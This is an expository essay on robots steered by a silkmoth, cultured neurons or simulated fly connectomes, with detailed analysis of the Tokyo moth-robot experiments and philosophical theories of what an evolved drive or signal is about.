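# Animals and Living Neurons as Machine Controllers, and How Far Their Behaviour Can Be Predicted

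## Letting an animal or living neurons steer a machine

A few machines are steered by a living animal, by nerve cells in a dish, or by a software copy of an animal's nervous system. In one built at the University of Tokyo, a male silkmoth walks on a light polystyrene ball at the front of a small two-wheeled robot. Its steps turn the ball, and the robot's motors reproduce the movement on the floor. When the researchers put the scent of a female silkmoth at the far end of a wind tunnel, all fourteen moths in the study drove the robot to it, according to IOP Publishing's *Insect drives robot to track down smells* (2013). The researchers did not have to write a program for tracing a smell to its source, because the moth already had a search strategy.

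In engineering, a machine's *controller* is the part that turns what the machine senses into actions. Its *policy* is the rule, written down or not, by which it picks an action in each situation. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines a policy as a mapping from states to actions, either deterministic (one action for each state) or stochastic (a probability for each possible action). A thermostat's policy can be written in one line. A moth also has a policy, though nobody has written it out in full. It is stochastic for practical purposes, because two moths given the same puff of scent do not take exactly the same path.

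The moth and its robot form a *closed loop*, in which the controller's actions change what it senses next. When the robot turns left, different air reaches the moth's antennae and affects the next step.

In the study of behaviour, a *drive* is an evolved disposition to seek or avoid something, such as mate-seeking in a moth or light avoidance in a cockroach. A *cue* is the physical signal that sets off or guides a drive. The cue for mate-seeking in the male silkmoth is bombykol, a scent molecule that the female releases.

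### Three arrangements

The Tokyo machine is an *insect-controlled robot*, in which a whole insect rides on board and the machine follows its movements. Garnet Hertz's *Cockroach Controlled Mobile Robot* is another. Lights around the cockroach turned it away from obstacles only some of the time. In a *cyborg insect*, the insect's own body is the vehicle, and electronics it carries steer it by stimulation.

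Much of this work is research on behaviour. When an animal drives a robot, an experimenter can change the robot's body without altering the animal. In *Insect-Controlled Robot*, Emoto, Ando and colleagues (2007) changed the forward gain of the motors, so that the same steps moved the robot at a different speed. The moth still found its way to the scent as well as before, so speed probably matters little to its strategy.

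There is also a practical motive, because police and rescue services rely on trained dogs to find drugs, explosives and disaster victims, and would like a machine that could share the work. Robots have trouble tracking a smell because it arrives in scattered patches, often with no steady gradient to follow. Noriyasu Ando, who led the study with the fourteen moths, pointed out that most chemical sensors also recover too slowly to follow the rapid changes that an insect detects.

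A second group of builders uses living nerve tissue instead of a whole animal. A *neural culture* is a group of nerve cells grown in a dish, usually as a flat layer. An *organoid* is a small three-dimensional tissue, grown from stem cells, that resembles part of an organ, here the brain. Either can lie on an *electrode array*, a chip surface that stimulates the cells and records from them. In October 2026 the Australian company Cortical Labs presented a robot dog steered by cultured neurons towards a target on a simple map. In *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Nield (2026) describes the technology as not yet particularly fast or efficient.

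People who work with cultures of living neurons usually give low power use as a reason. Talavera and Ulmann (2025), in *Brain Organoid Computing*, compare the human brain's roughly 20 watts with the Frontier supercomputer's 24.6 megawatts, and estimate that the brain is a thousand to a million times more efficient for the same amount of computation. That estimate is for a whole brain, which has about a hundred billion cells. By their count an organoid has at most about 100,000, and it needs equipment to keep it alive. Zhou, Tanneberg and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Neurocomputation*, measured a median power draw of 22.7 watts for Cortical Labs' CL1, the unit that houses a culture and its electrodes. The CL1 therefore uses about as much power as a human brain to support something like 200,000 neurons. A workstation with a graphics processor uses far more, 579 to 641 watts on the figures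 they cite, but the two machines do different work, and Zhou and colleagues warn against comparing them by counting arithmetic operations.

The claim that living neurons can learn from little data is better supported. In *Dynamic Network Plasticity and Sample Efficiency in Biological Neural Cultures*, cultures playing the video game Pong made better use of limited experience than three deep reinforcement learning programs, which learn by trial and error. Zhou and colleagues had cultures steer a simulated agent towards food on a small grid. A deep Q-network, a standard deep reinforcement learning program, needed at least four times as many episodes to match the score that the cultures reached after five. But to find 12 ways of stimulating the cultures that worked consistently, the team had to screen about 1,300 combinations over 4,000 hours. They also tuned the deep Q-network over about 9,500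 settings, though that work did not involve waiting for living cells to respond.

Software can also copy an animal's circuit or instinct. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, ran two wiring diagrams of the fruit fly's whole central nervous system, about 160,000 neurons each, as simulated networks inside simulated bodies. The wiring alone produced reflexes, such as extending the proboscis to sugar, and signals that could command flight, but Muñoz Arias had to add engineered controllers for coordinated walking and stable flight. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) also uses the wiring of a fly's brain to control a simulated body. Other projects copy a behaviour. For example, *Emergent Control of Ant Learning Walks in a Mobile Robot* (2026) reproduces in a robot the walks ants make to learn the surroundings of their nest.

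Copying an animal's neural wiring in a program helps researchers test how much of a behaviour depends on the wiring and how much on the muscles and the body. It also appeals to engineers, because they can pause, duplicate and inspect a program. Ando's team studied how a moth steers a machine partly to build an "artificial brain" that could one day replace the moth.

### Cue, behaviour, function and objective

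For an engineer, saying that the moth is looking for a female conflates several things that can occur separately.

Bombykol sets off a fixed sequence of walking manoeuvres in the male silkmoth: a surge forward, a zigzag and a loop. The male walks only when it detects the molecule, according to *Identification of Exploration and Exploitation Balance in the Silkmoth Olfactory Search Behavior*. The *evolved function* of a drive is the effect for which selection kept it, here finding a mate. The *designer's objective* is what the builder of the machine wants done, and the Tokyo team's long-term hope was for robots that trace environmental spills and leaks.

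Male silkmoths can find a mate by following bombykol because its source is ordinarily a female. In *A Single Sex Pheromone Receptor Determines Chemical Response Specificity of Sexual Behavior*, Sakurai, Mitsuno and colleagues (2011) gave males a gene for a scent receptor from the diamondback moth, which was active in the neurons that normally detect bombykol. Those neurons then also fired in response to a component of the diamondback's scent. The males tracked this scent with their usual zigzags and tried to copulate with the filter paper that carried it. In a wind tunnel, they reached its source about as quickly as they reached bombykol (57 seconds on average against 63, a difference well within chance).

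So the whole sequence can run to its end with no mate nearby. The firing of one class of neurons sets it off, whatever made them fire.

*Goal inheritance* means that a machine using a drive as its controller takes on the drive's target along with its skill. The moth robot seeks bombykol, the silkmoth's sex pheromone, so it will travel the length of the tunnel to a scrap of scented paper but has no reason to approach a leaking solvent tank. This mismatch did no harm in the Tokyo experiments because the researchers had put bombykol where they wanted the robot to go. A real leak does not give off bombykol, so someone has to find a way to make the robot seek the leak.

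### The loop in symbols

Zhou and colleagues describe their system as a chain of three steps, and the same notation fits the moth:

u = e(x),  v = b(u),  y = d(v)

The *encoder* e turns information about the task, x, into a stimulus u. The living part b responds with v, and the *decoder* d turns that response into the action y. The policy of the whole machine is therefore y = d(b(e(x))). The action y changes the next x, which closes the loop.

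| Machine | Information x | Encoder e | Part in the middle, b | Decoder d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moth robot | scent in the air ahead | fans that bring the air to the antennae | the moth | motors that turn the ball's rotation into wheel movement |
| Culture on a grid (Zhou and colleagues) | direction in which the food odour is strongest | electrical pulses at a low, middle or high frequency | the cultured neurons | spike counts in three regions, one for each action |
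| Simulated fly (Muñoz Arias) | joint angles, tastes, images | rules that set the firing of sensory neurons | the copied wiring | simulated actuators that turn spikes into torque |

The designer writes e and d, but evolution and growth produced b. Even in the simulated fly, where b runs as code that anyone can read, its structure comes from the animal.

This limits what engineering at the two ends can do. If two situations produce the same stimulus, e(x₁) = e(x₂), the machine has to treat them alike. If the living part responds to two stimuli in the same way, b(u₁) = b(u₂), no decoder can tell them apart. When responses vary from trial to trial, the same limit applies if both stimuli produce each response with the same probability. For example, if a moth stands still in both clean air and solvent vapour, the decoder can't distinguish the two, and better motors will not help it detect a leak.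 The designer has to change e, so that a leak reaches the moth as a stimulus it follows, or change b, as Sakurai and colleagues did by transplanting a gene.

Living parts also change over time, so b carries a time index in the full version of the model. The cells change with the stimulation they have received, with their own past activity, and sometimes without any outside cause. Zhou and colleagues kept e and d fixed during each trial, so any improvement had to come from the cells. They also used *feedback*, a further stimulus that depends on how the last action turned out. Feedback gives the designer only indirect influence over b, because the designer chooses the stimulus but not how the cells change in response.

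### Setting the objective and predicting the behaviour

Anyone who builds such a machine has to work out how to set an objective for a controller that may already have one. With a moth, the designer must align an existing drive with the task. *Shaping Embodied Neural Networks for Adaptive Goal-directed Behavior* lists the absence of behavioural drives among the advantages of cultured networks for research, and if cultures do lack drives, the designer must supply the objective through stimulation. Tissue cut from an animal may fall somewhere between the two. The same paper describes a robot controlled by the brainstem of a lamprey, a jawless fish. The robot tended to compensate when experimenters made the sensors on one side more or less sensitive, though nobody had given it a goal.

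The other question is how well anyone can predict the machine's behaviour outside the conditions in which its controller evolved or was tested. A drive's *original environment* is the set of conditions in which selection shaped it, and a wind tunnel with a robot in it is already fairly different from those conditions.

Predicting behaviour here can mean predicting a single action (whether the moth will turn left now), an average success rate (how many moths in a hundred will reach the source), or a type of failure (what the moth will do wrong if it fails). Success at one of these does not guarantee success at another. For example, knowing that there were fourteen arrivals out of fourteen helps a good deal in estimating the average success rate in that tunnel, but hardly at all in predicting the next turn.

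The cultures on the grid scored well on average but often made the wrong move. Under the best one per cent of stimulation settings, they scored about a quarter higher than the deep Q-network with the same amount of experience. Under those settings, their action matched the correct one 39 per cent of the time in the first episode and 53 per cent in the fifth; chance would give 33 per cent. An observer who predicted the correct move every time would have been wrong nearly half the time in the fifth episode.

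Two systems with the same average performance can also differ in how predictable they are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) illustrates this with imaginary self-driving cars that perform equally well on average, though some are much easier to predict case by case. A car that fails whenever there is fog is preferable to one that fails equally often at random, because its owner can leave it at home in fog. *Artificial Intelligence Nomenclature Identified From Delphi Study on Key Issues* (2022) similarly separates predictability from reliability, because a failure can be predictable. The moth is fairly predictable in this sense. Nobody can give its exact path in advance, but one can say with some confidence that scented paper will lure it. Hertz's cockroach is less predictable, because it sometimes turned from the lights and sometimes drove straight into the wall.

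Some of these predictions can fail under new conditions while others hold. In *Insect-inspired Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control* (2026), a control policy modelled on the insect brain had its largest advantage over other designs in the conditions it had trained on. Under stress it only matched one of them, and in another group of tests every design failed. Muñoz Arias found a more robust behaviour when replacing the simulated fly's actuators with various artificial muscles and motors. The reflex that resists a push on the leg persisted in all 20 settings with one fly's wiring and in 19 of 20 with the other's. But walking speed, tested with an engineered controller coordinating the legs, fell by more than half with the slowest actuators.

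## The robot driven by a silkmoth

The moth robot from the University of Tokyo allows an unusually direct test of such predictions. Its builders can weaken one motor, delay both, or swap left and right, and count how often the moth still reaches the scent. Understanding the results requires some knowledge of how a male silkmoth searches.

### The search programme

Bombykol sets off a *surge*, in which the moth walks straight ahead. If the scent stops, the moth zigzags, with longer and longer gaps between turns, and then walks a loop of more than 360 degrees. A new whiff at any point interrupts this sequence and starts another surge. Takasaki, Namiki and Kanzaki (2012), in *Use of bilateral information to determine the walking direction*, report that a tenth of a second of scent is enough to set off the surge and the zigzag.

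This programme suits the way scent travels. Moving air breaks a scent into thin filaments with clean air between them, so even a moth in the middle of a plume smells nothing some of the time. A moth that loses the scent can't tell whether it is between filaments or has walked out of the plume. Zigzagging makes sense in either case, because the moth searches to both sides while staying close to the last place it smelled something. When filaments are frequent, each one restarts the surge before the moth has zigzagged far, so its path is almost straight. The same rules produce a wide search when filaments are rare. The moth can follow them without a map or even an estimate of its distance from the female.

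The surge can also bend to one side. Takasaki and colleagues puffed bombykol at each antenna separately and found that the moth's first turn was usually towards the stronger puff. A 50-millisecond difference in timing between the antennae also biased the turn, but a 25-millisecond difference did not.

In *A simple behaviour provides accuracy and flexibility in odour plume tracking* (2015), Ando and Kanzaki describe the surge as a reflex and the zigzag as a pre-programmed movement driven by internal signals. On their account, the surge is the only phase in which the moth can change direction in response to what it senses, and the only one in which it corrects its course by *optic flow*, the movement of the scene across its eyes.

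In *Development of automatic insect-tracking robot system for measuring local activity changes*, Sekiwa, Ibuki and Shigaki (2025) infer that the moth does not necessarily head for the strongest scent, and that it may head for wherever it is most likely to smell something again. They built a motorised frame that follows a freely walking moth and holds an antenna above it, wired to an amplifier, to record the scent arriving there. The antenna responded strongly early in the search, when the moth still had some way to go.

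The silkmoth is the adult form of the silkworm, which people have bred for silk for thousands of years. *Identification of Exploration and Exploitation Balance in the Silkmoth Olfactory Search Behavior* notes that it has wings but cannot fly. Domestication is convenient for laboratories, because researchers can buy the pupae and keep the adults in an incubator, but it makes the moth's original environment hard to determine. Takasaki and colleagues compare the moth's walking surge and zigzag to the upwind surges and zigzags of flying moths. Selection therefore probably shaped the basic pattern in flying ancestors, in open air, long before domestication. According to Ando and Kanzaki, nobody has demonstrated in this species that steering by the difference between the antennae works in turbulent natural air.

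### From the moth's steps to the wheels

To mount a moth on the robot, the experimenters wipe the scales off the moth's back and glue it to a folded strip of thin plastic on the end of a copper wire. The strip bends enough for the moth's body to rise and fall as it walks. They then lower the moth onto a white polystyrene ball, 50 mm across and about 2 grams in weight, that floats on air from a blower.

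An optical sensor from a computer mouse, mounted behind the moth, measures how far the ball's surface has moved, to about a quarter of a millimetre. A small on-board computer converts the readings into commands for two motors, one for each wheel.

The scent reaches the moth through two tubes, one on each side of the robot. A fan behind each tube draws in air from near the floor and blows it over the antenna on the same side. A partition keeps the two streams apart. A transparent canopy over the moth channels the air and lets it see out. The robot depends on this air supply because the moth sits 90 mm above the floor and the scent travels below it. Without the tubes, fans and canopy, the robot failed in all ten runs and circled until it stopped. A silkmoth normally circles when it fails to regain the scent.

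The sensor gives two numbers for each short interval: Δy, how far the ball has rolled in the forward direction, and Δx, how far its surface has moved sideways. If G is the motor gain, D_ball the diameter of the ball and D_wheel the distance between the wheels, the wheels travel

ΔL_left = G · (Δy + Δx · D_wheel / D_ball)

ΔL_right = G · (Δy − Δx · D_wheel / D_ball)

The robot as a whole then moves forward by ΔL and turns by Δθ (in radians, clockwise when positive):

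ΔL = (ΔL_left + ΔL_right) / 2

Δθ = (ΔL_left − ΔL_right) / D_wheel

Suppose the moth turns on the spot and moves the surface of the ball 5 mm sideways. The gain is 1, the ball is 50 mm across and the wheels are 120 mm apart. Since 5 × 120 / 50 = 12, the left wheel moves 12 mm forward and the right wheel moves 12 mm back. The robot turns by 24 / 120 = 0.2 radians, or about 11.5 degrees, without advancing. If the moth had also walked 10 mm forward, the left wheel would have moved 22 mm forward and the right wheel 2 mm back, so the robot would have made the same turn and advanced 10 mm.

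Substituting the wheel equations into the last equation gives Δθ = 2GΔx / D_ball, because the distance between the wheels cancels out. A sideways movement of 5 mm on a ball with a radius of 25 mm is a rotation of 0.2 radians. At a gain of 1, the robot turns through the same angle as the ball and covers the same distance. Apart from small errors, it therefore follows the path the moth would have taken on the floor.

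The robot can match a searching silkmoth's top speeds, 24.8 mm per second forward and 96.3 degrees per second in turning, with a precision of at least 96 per cent, but it lags behind the moth's steps by up to 200 milliseconds. At top speed, the delay amounts to 5 mm of forward movement and 19 degrees of turning. The forward lag hardly matters, but the turning lag might.

The mechanical setup can also cause extra movements. If the wire holds the moth too low, the moth pushes back against the pressure and walks backwards. If the ball is too heavy for the moth to hold still, the robot's motion spins the ball, the sensor registers this as walking, and the robot rocks back and forth without the moth taking a step.

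When properly adjusted, the robot did about as well as a walking moth. In one comparison, all ten freely walking moths found the source, in a median of 46.5 seconds, and the robot found it in all seven runs, in a median of 48.1 seconds. The robot's paths spread more widely from side to side, partly because its tubes reach much further out than a moth's antennae.

### A motor that pulls to one side, and a motor that lags

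Ando, Emoto and Kanzaki (2013), in *Odour-tracking capability of a silkmoth driving a mobile robot with turning bias*, disturbed the robot in two ways. They first gave the motors unequal power, so that the robot veered to one side. The University of Tokyo described this as an imitation of motor failure.

In the equations, this kind of bias means the two wheels have different gains. With illustrative gains of 0.8 on the left and 1 on the right, a moth that walks 600 mm straight ahead moves the left wheel 480 mm and the right wheel 600 mm, so the robot turns about 57 degrees to the left. To keep the robot straight, the moth would have to turn the ball about one degree to the right for every 10 mm it walked.

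The moths compensated for the bias. According to Live Science's *Insect Drives Tiny Robot Toward Seductive Smells* (2013), they reached the source in about 80 per cent of runs with the bias, compared with every run without it. With white paper over the canopy and no bias, they reached it in about 84 per cent of runs, and with both the paper and the bias, in 54 per cent.

If the two handicaps had acted independently, the combined rate would have been about 67 per cent, the product of the two separate rates. The observed rate was lower, as one would expect if the moth uses its eyes to correct the bias, though percentages alone can't show that the gap is more than chance. The robot's paths offer separate evidence that smell helps. Ando and colleagues found that the robot's route shifted towards the edge of the plume with the bias. One tube takes in more scent than the other there, so the moth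 has a reason to keep turning back.

The moth didn't have to learn to steer with the faulty motor. Ando compared the task to riding an unbalanced bicycle, which a person has to practise, and told IOP Publishing that the moth manages it with simple, fast feedback alone. The moth didn't need a model of the fault, because drifting off course changed what it smelled and saw, and its ordinary responses to those changes steered the robot back on course.

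The second disturbance was a delay. The on-board computer can store the moth's steps and pass them to the motors later, adding up to a second to the built-in lag. Live Science reported that the moth's control got gradually worse as the delay increased, but that it still drove the robot to the source most of the time.

The effect of a delay depends on where in the loop it falls. *Usage of a Sensory-Motor Intervention System for Understanding the Adaptive Behavior* (Shigaki and Ando, 2024) describes an extended robot in which an electronic odour sensor detects the scent and triggers a puff of bombykol for the moth. Tracking got worse as the interval between detection and puff grew, but delaying this robot's motors did not lower the success rate. A likely reason is that a moth whose robot responds late can still correct its course by the scent it smells now, whereas a moth that receives the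 scent late is responding to a place the robot has already left. For an engineer who wants to replace the antennae with electronics, a slow sensor is therefore a bigger concern than a slow motor.

### Swapping left and right

In the 2015 experiment, Ando and Kanzaki reversed the robot's steering. They could do this by crossing the two air tubes, so that scent from the left reached the right antenna, or by crossing the motor cables, so that the robot turned right when the moth turned left. Either change alone should make the robot turn away from the stronger scent, and both together should restore the normal response.

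The researchers confirmed this in a short test by puffing bombykol into one tube for half a second and measuring which way the robot turned. It normally turned towards the puff within the next second or two. It turned away when either the tubes or the cables were crossed, and towards the puff when both were crossed.

The main test took place in a wind tunnel 1.8 metres long and 0.9 metres wide, with a wind of 0.7 metres per second. The robot started 600 mm downwind of a source that released 200-millisecond puffs of bombykol, two per second, and it faced the source. A run succeeded if the moth came within 120 mm of the source while facing roughly towards it, or if a tube touched the source. It failed if the robot stopped, hit a wall outside the plume, or had not arrived after 240 seconds. With nothing crossed and the tubes set wide apart, the slowest run took 60.3 seconds, about a quarter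 of the time limit.

The researchers also varied the distance between the tube openings. The wide gap was 90 mm, far more than the distance between a silkmoth's antennae, and often left one opening inside the plume and the other outside. The narrow gap was 20 mm, close to the natural distance, and usually left both openings in the plume or both out of it, which gave the moth much less difference to steer by. In half of the conditions, the researchers blocked much of the moth's view by sticking white paper to the canopy. They used 196 moths, only seven of them twice. The numbers of successful runs were as follows.

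| | Wide gap | Narrow gap | Wide gap, view covered | Narrow gap, view covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing crossed | 12 of 12 (100%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 13 of 13 (100%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) |
| Air tubes crossed | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) | 11 of 12 (91.7%) |
| Motor cables crossed | 7 of 12 (58.3%) | 8 of 13 (61.5%) | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 10 of 13 (76.9%) |
| Both crossed | 11 of 15 (73.3%) | 11 of 14 (78.6%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8 of 12 (66.7%) |

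Each cell holds only 12 to 15 runs, so a single moth shifts a percentage by seven or eight points, and the difference between 61.5 and 58.3 per cent is too small to be meaningful. Even 12 successes out of 12 are compatible with a true failure rate well above zero. Ando and Kanzaki therefore compared how success built up over time, which also takes slow arrivals into account. By that measure, every kind of crossing made the robot perform significantly worse than the normal arrangement, at both gaps, as long as the moth had its full view.

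More surprisingly, a robot with only its tubes or only its cables crossed still reached the source in 70 of 99 runs across all four columns, even though it first responded to scent on one side by turning toward the other side.

The recorded paths suggest how the robot still reaches the source with the tubes crossed. A whiff inside the plume sends the robot out of it, where the scent stops and the moth begins to zigzag. Eventually one of the moth's turns brings the robot back in, and the next whiff sends it out again. The robot works its way up the edge of the plume this way, taking longer and following a messier route, until it arrives.

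Ando and Kanzaki also looked for this in the robot's turns. For each movement that began with the robot facing roughly towards the source, they plotted the size of the turn against how far off target the robot had been pointing. A slope of −1 would mean that turns corrected the error completely on average, and a slope of 0 would mean that they were unrelated to it. With nothing crossed, the slope was about −0.73 at the wide gap and −0.75 at the narrow one. With the tubes crossed at the narrow gap, it was still −0.44, so the robot tended to turn towards the source even though its steering by scent pushed it the other way. At the wide gap, where crossing the tubes gave the moth a strong scent difference in the wrong direction, there was no significant slope. This fits their explanation that the zigzag corrects the robot's heading and has more to overcome when the misleading signal is strong.

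### Why two reversals did not cancel

In the plume, with the moth's view open, the robot reached the source in only 22 of 29 runs when both the tubes and the cables were crossed (bottom row of the table), compared with 24 of 24 when nothing was crossed (top row). The puff test had suggested that the two results would be similar, because the robot with both crossed turned towards a puff just as it normally does.

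Crossing the motor cables reverses both how the robot turns in response to scent and what the moth sees when it turns. Crossing the tubes can undo the first reversal but not the second.

An animal that turns to the right sees the world sweep to the left. Many animals reflexively turn with a moving scene, which helps them hold a straight course when something pushes them off it. This *optomotor response* would get in the way of deliberate turns, because every turn to the right would trigger a correction to the left. Ando and Kanzaki propose that the silkmoth avoids the problem with a *corollary discharge*, an internal copy of the command to turn, which cancels the visual motion expected from the turn.

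A simplified version in symbols shows what goes wrong. Let the moth command a turn of c, and let the robot turn by s · c, where s is 1 with normal cables and −1 with crossed ones. The scene then moves across the moth's eyes by −s · c. The moth's internal copy predicts −c. What remains after the prediction is subtracted is

−s · c − (−c) = (1 − s) · c

With normal cables this is zero, and the turn goes ahead undisturbed. With crossed cables it is 2c. The whole scene then appears to the moth to slide in the direction it is already turning, by twice the expected amount, and the moth reflexively turns further that way. This moves the scene again, and the cycle repeats. Shigaki and Ando describe this as positive visual feedback. In the wind tunnel, it made the robot circle repeatedly, sometimes in the middle of the plume.

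The data from the wide gap support this account well. Crossing the cables made the average turn significantly longer, but crossing the tubes did not. When the researchers covered the moth's view, crossing the cables no longer lengthened the turns significantly. With the view covered and both the tubes and the cables crossed, success returned to 12 out of 12. This last result is the strongest evidence, because one would normally expect a moth to be worse at finding anything with its view covered.

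The explanation is less secure at the narrow gap. The robot with crossed cables kept circling even with the moth's view covered, and with the cables and tubes both crossed it succeeded in only 8 of 12 runs. Ando and Kanzaki suggest that other senses, such as those that detect body movement, provide a similar signal. When the scent is nearly equal on both sides, the moth has little reason to turn either way, and a slight bias in the moth or the robot could cause an accidental turn that starts the circling. They did not test this. The robot with nothing crossed succeeded in only 11 of 14 runs in that series, and none of the three altered conditions differed significantly from it, so the 91.7 per cent success rate with crossed tubes is not evidence that crossing them helped.

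*Multisensory-motor integration in olfactory navigation of silkmoth, Bombyx mori* (2021) tested moths in a virtual reality system that controlled scent, wind and visual motion separately, and found a smaller role for vision. Wind direction was important for an effective search. Vision influenced how fast the moths turned but did not appear to matter much for finding the source. This may not conflict with the robot results. The robot's fans blow air over the moth from the same angle whichever way the robot faces, so the moth on board can't feel where the wind comes from and may have to rely more on its eyes. If so, the importance of vision on the robot is partly a product of the robot's design, and it would be risky to assume that vision matters as much to a silkmoth on the ground.

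### Predicting the altered robot

Crossing the tubes did not ruin the search, because the silkmoth's zigzag doesn't depend on the direction of the scent and kept working. Someone who knew only that silkmoths turn towards the stronger scent would have expected the search to fail. Visual feedback over many turns caused trouble for the robot with both crossings. The puff test was accurate about the first turn after a puff but did not reveal this problem, so someone who had seen only that test would have expected the robot to perform as well as it did without the crossings.

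Knowing how the moth works helped more in predicting how the robot would fail than how often. One can work out from the moth's search programme and visual reflex that crossed tubes will make the robot follow the edge of the plume and crossed cables will make it circle. One cannot derive the figure of 58 per cent from them, and it probably also depends on the conditions. In another series at the wide gap, with ten times as much bombykol on the filter paper and the moth's view open, the robot reached the source in 8 of 10 runs with the tubes crossed and 10 of 11 with the cables crossed. The improvement could be due to chance, because the samples are small, but a stronger scent could also help by giving the moth more opportunities to surge.

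The starting position limits the predictions further. In the 2015 runs, the robot began inside the plume, 600 mm from the source and pointing straight at it. A machine looking for a leak or a buried survivor would usually start outside any plume. A male silkmoth wouldn't search there, because it walks only when it detects bombykol.

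## What a borrowed drive aims at, and how a designer can redirect it

A male silkmoth that walks towards bombykol could be seeking the molecule, the female that releases it, or offspring. Watching silkmoths in their original environment would not show which, because the three occur together there. As a rule, only females release bombykol, and a male has offspring only by mating with one. If bombykol is ahead exactly when a female is, "approach bombykol" and "approach females" produce the same action every time, and no amount of observation can distinguish the two policies.

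A designer can test whether the moth is seeking bombykol or a female by putting bombykol on a piece of paper. If the moth is seeking bombykol, the robot will go wherever someone puts the scent. If it is seeking a female, it should lose interest when it finds only paper, and the robot would be much harder to use. Philosophers have debated a similar question for decades, mostly using the example of a frog.

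### The frog and the pellet

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues reported that a frog will starve among food that doesn't move, but will leap at any object the size of an insect or worm that moves like one. To find out what the eye sends to the brain, they recorded from single fibres of the optic nerve while using magnets to move objects around the inside of a metal hemisphere in front of the frog's eye. One type of fibre fired when a small dark object entered its part of the view, and kept firing if the object stopped there. It did not respond to the straight edge of a large object or to a change in the lighting.

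They also tried a colour photograph of flowers and grass, taken from a frog's point of view. The fibre did not respond when they waved the photograph in front of the eye. It responded strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and waved both together.

These fibres respond to something small, dark and moving against its background, which in a pond is usually a bug. Lettvin and colleagues, who found them, were tempted to call them "bug perceivers". Philosophers who took up the example often replace the bug with a pellet, which can set off the same signal. The frog makes a mistake when it snaps at the pellet if the signal is about a fly or about food, but not if it is about something small, dark and moving.

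Many of these philosophers look for the answer in evolved functions. A *teleological* theory of content holds that what a mental state is about depends at least partly on functions, usually evolved ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*. Such a theory allows for signals that are wrong. A heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, and a signal with the function of marking flies can likewise go off when there is no fly. But the frog's evolutionary history seems to support several answers about what its signal is about. *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* calls this the indeterminacy problem, which a theory has if it allows several contents where science and common sense allow one.

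Fred Dretske suggested that a signal represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In his account, a signal R indicates a condition C only if P(C | R) = 1 in the relevant surroundings. Sense organs do seem to exist to carry information, which makes the idea appealing, but Dretske saw a problem in certain ocean bacteria. Their tiny internal magnets pull them towards magnetic north and so down into the low-oxygen sediment they need. A bar magnet can lead them upwards instead, which kills them. This looks like a false signal about where oxygen is low, but one can equally say that the magnets' function is to indicate the local magnetic field, which they did correctly.

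Dretske argued in 1986 that a signal can be about a distant thing only in a creature that can learn new ways of detecting that thing. A dog that finds its owner by smell, voice or the sound of the car seems to be looking for the owner, because the owner is all these cues have in common. As far as anyone knows, a male silkmoth recognises females only by the scent of bombykol, so on this view there would be no fact about whether it seeks the scent or the female. The main objection is that the view rules out error in innate perception, and Dretske later seems to have dropped the general requirement.

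Ruth Millikan asks instead what had to be true for the signal to do the frog's ancestors any good. Snapping fed a frog only when there was food in front of it, so the signal means that there is food there, and the frog is wrong about the pellet. Millikan (1990), in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox*, applied the same reasoning to the male hoverfly, which is much closer to the moth. It hovers in one spot and darts after passing females, but also after pebbles and distant birds. The biologists Collett and Land had worked out the rule that sets its turn:

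turn = θ − ω/10 ± 180°

Here θ is the angle of the target's image from the centre of the retina, in degrees, and ω is the image's speed in degrees per second. An image at 60° that moves at 100° per second produces a turn of 130° (60 − 10 − 180 = −130, where the sign gives the direction). The turn puts the fly on course to intercept the target if the target has the size and speed of a female.

Millikan counts both following this rule and catching females among the fly's biological purposes, because its ancestors caught females by following the rule. The fly also very reliably chases everything that takes up about half a degree of its view, but doing so is not one of its purposes, because chasing pebbles never helped a hoverfly reproduce.

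Paul Pietroski objects to this approach with a story about imaginary creatures called kimu. A mutation lets some kimu see red, which they enjoy so much that they climb a hill every morning to see it. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the kimu's brain state is about the absence of snorf. But a kimu may never have met a snorf, and if someone plants a red flag in a crowd of snorf, the kimu will eagerly join them. Millikan accepts this consequence, but it is awkward for anyone who hopes to use the theory for prediction, because an observer who knew only that the state meant "no snorf here" would not expect the kimu to walk up to the flag.

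Critics also complain that Millikan's theory gives signals absurdly specific contents. An infected fly does a frog no good, so the frog's signal might have to mean "uninfected food". According to a later revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Millikan replies that nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infection, so the visual system cannot have the function of indicating that food is uninfected.

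Karen Neander argues that the frog's visual signal represents something small, dark and moving. Selection can favour only sensitivities that an animal has, and the frog's visual system was never sensitive to nutrition. Her account fits the way neuroscientists explain vision, in which the brain registers visible features first. One worry is that it leaves too little room for error, since a frog could fill its stomach with pellets without misrepresenting anything. But it still allows some errors, such as when a frog with damage to the thalamus, a part of the brain, tries to catch an experimenter's hand or even its own limbs, which are neither small nor fly-like.

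Jerry Fodor thought the whole project fails. If flies and small, dark, moving things always came together in the frog's habitat, then snapping at one was as useful as snapping at the other, and selection could not have favoured either description. The usual reply is that selection works through causes. Hearts always thump when they pump, but only the pumping helped animals survive. This answers Fodor's argument as it stands but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, doesn't settle the frog's case, because both properties helped the frog get fed. It got its food by detecting small, dark, moving things. Detecting, catching, digesting and reproducing form a causal chain, and every link contributed to selection. A theorist needs a further reason to pick one link, and Millikan and Neander give different reasons.

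### When the scent and the female come apart

The moth's drive has a similar chain, from bombykol to walking, a female, mating and offspring. But a drive is closer to a desire than to a belief, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content* points out that belief-like states have dominated this debate. David Papineau does have an account of desires, in which a desire is for the effect that led selection to favour it. On that account, the moth's goal could be offspring. The standard objection is that people can want sex without wanting babies, even if selection favoured the desire for sex because it led to babies.

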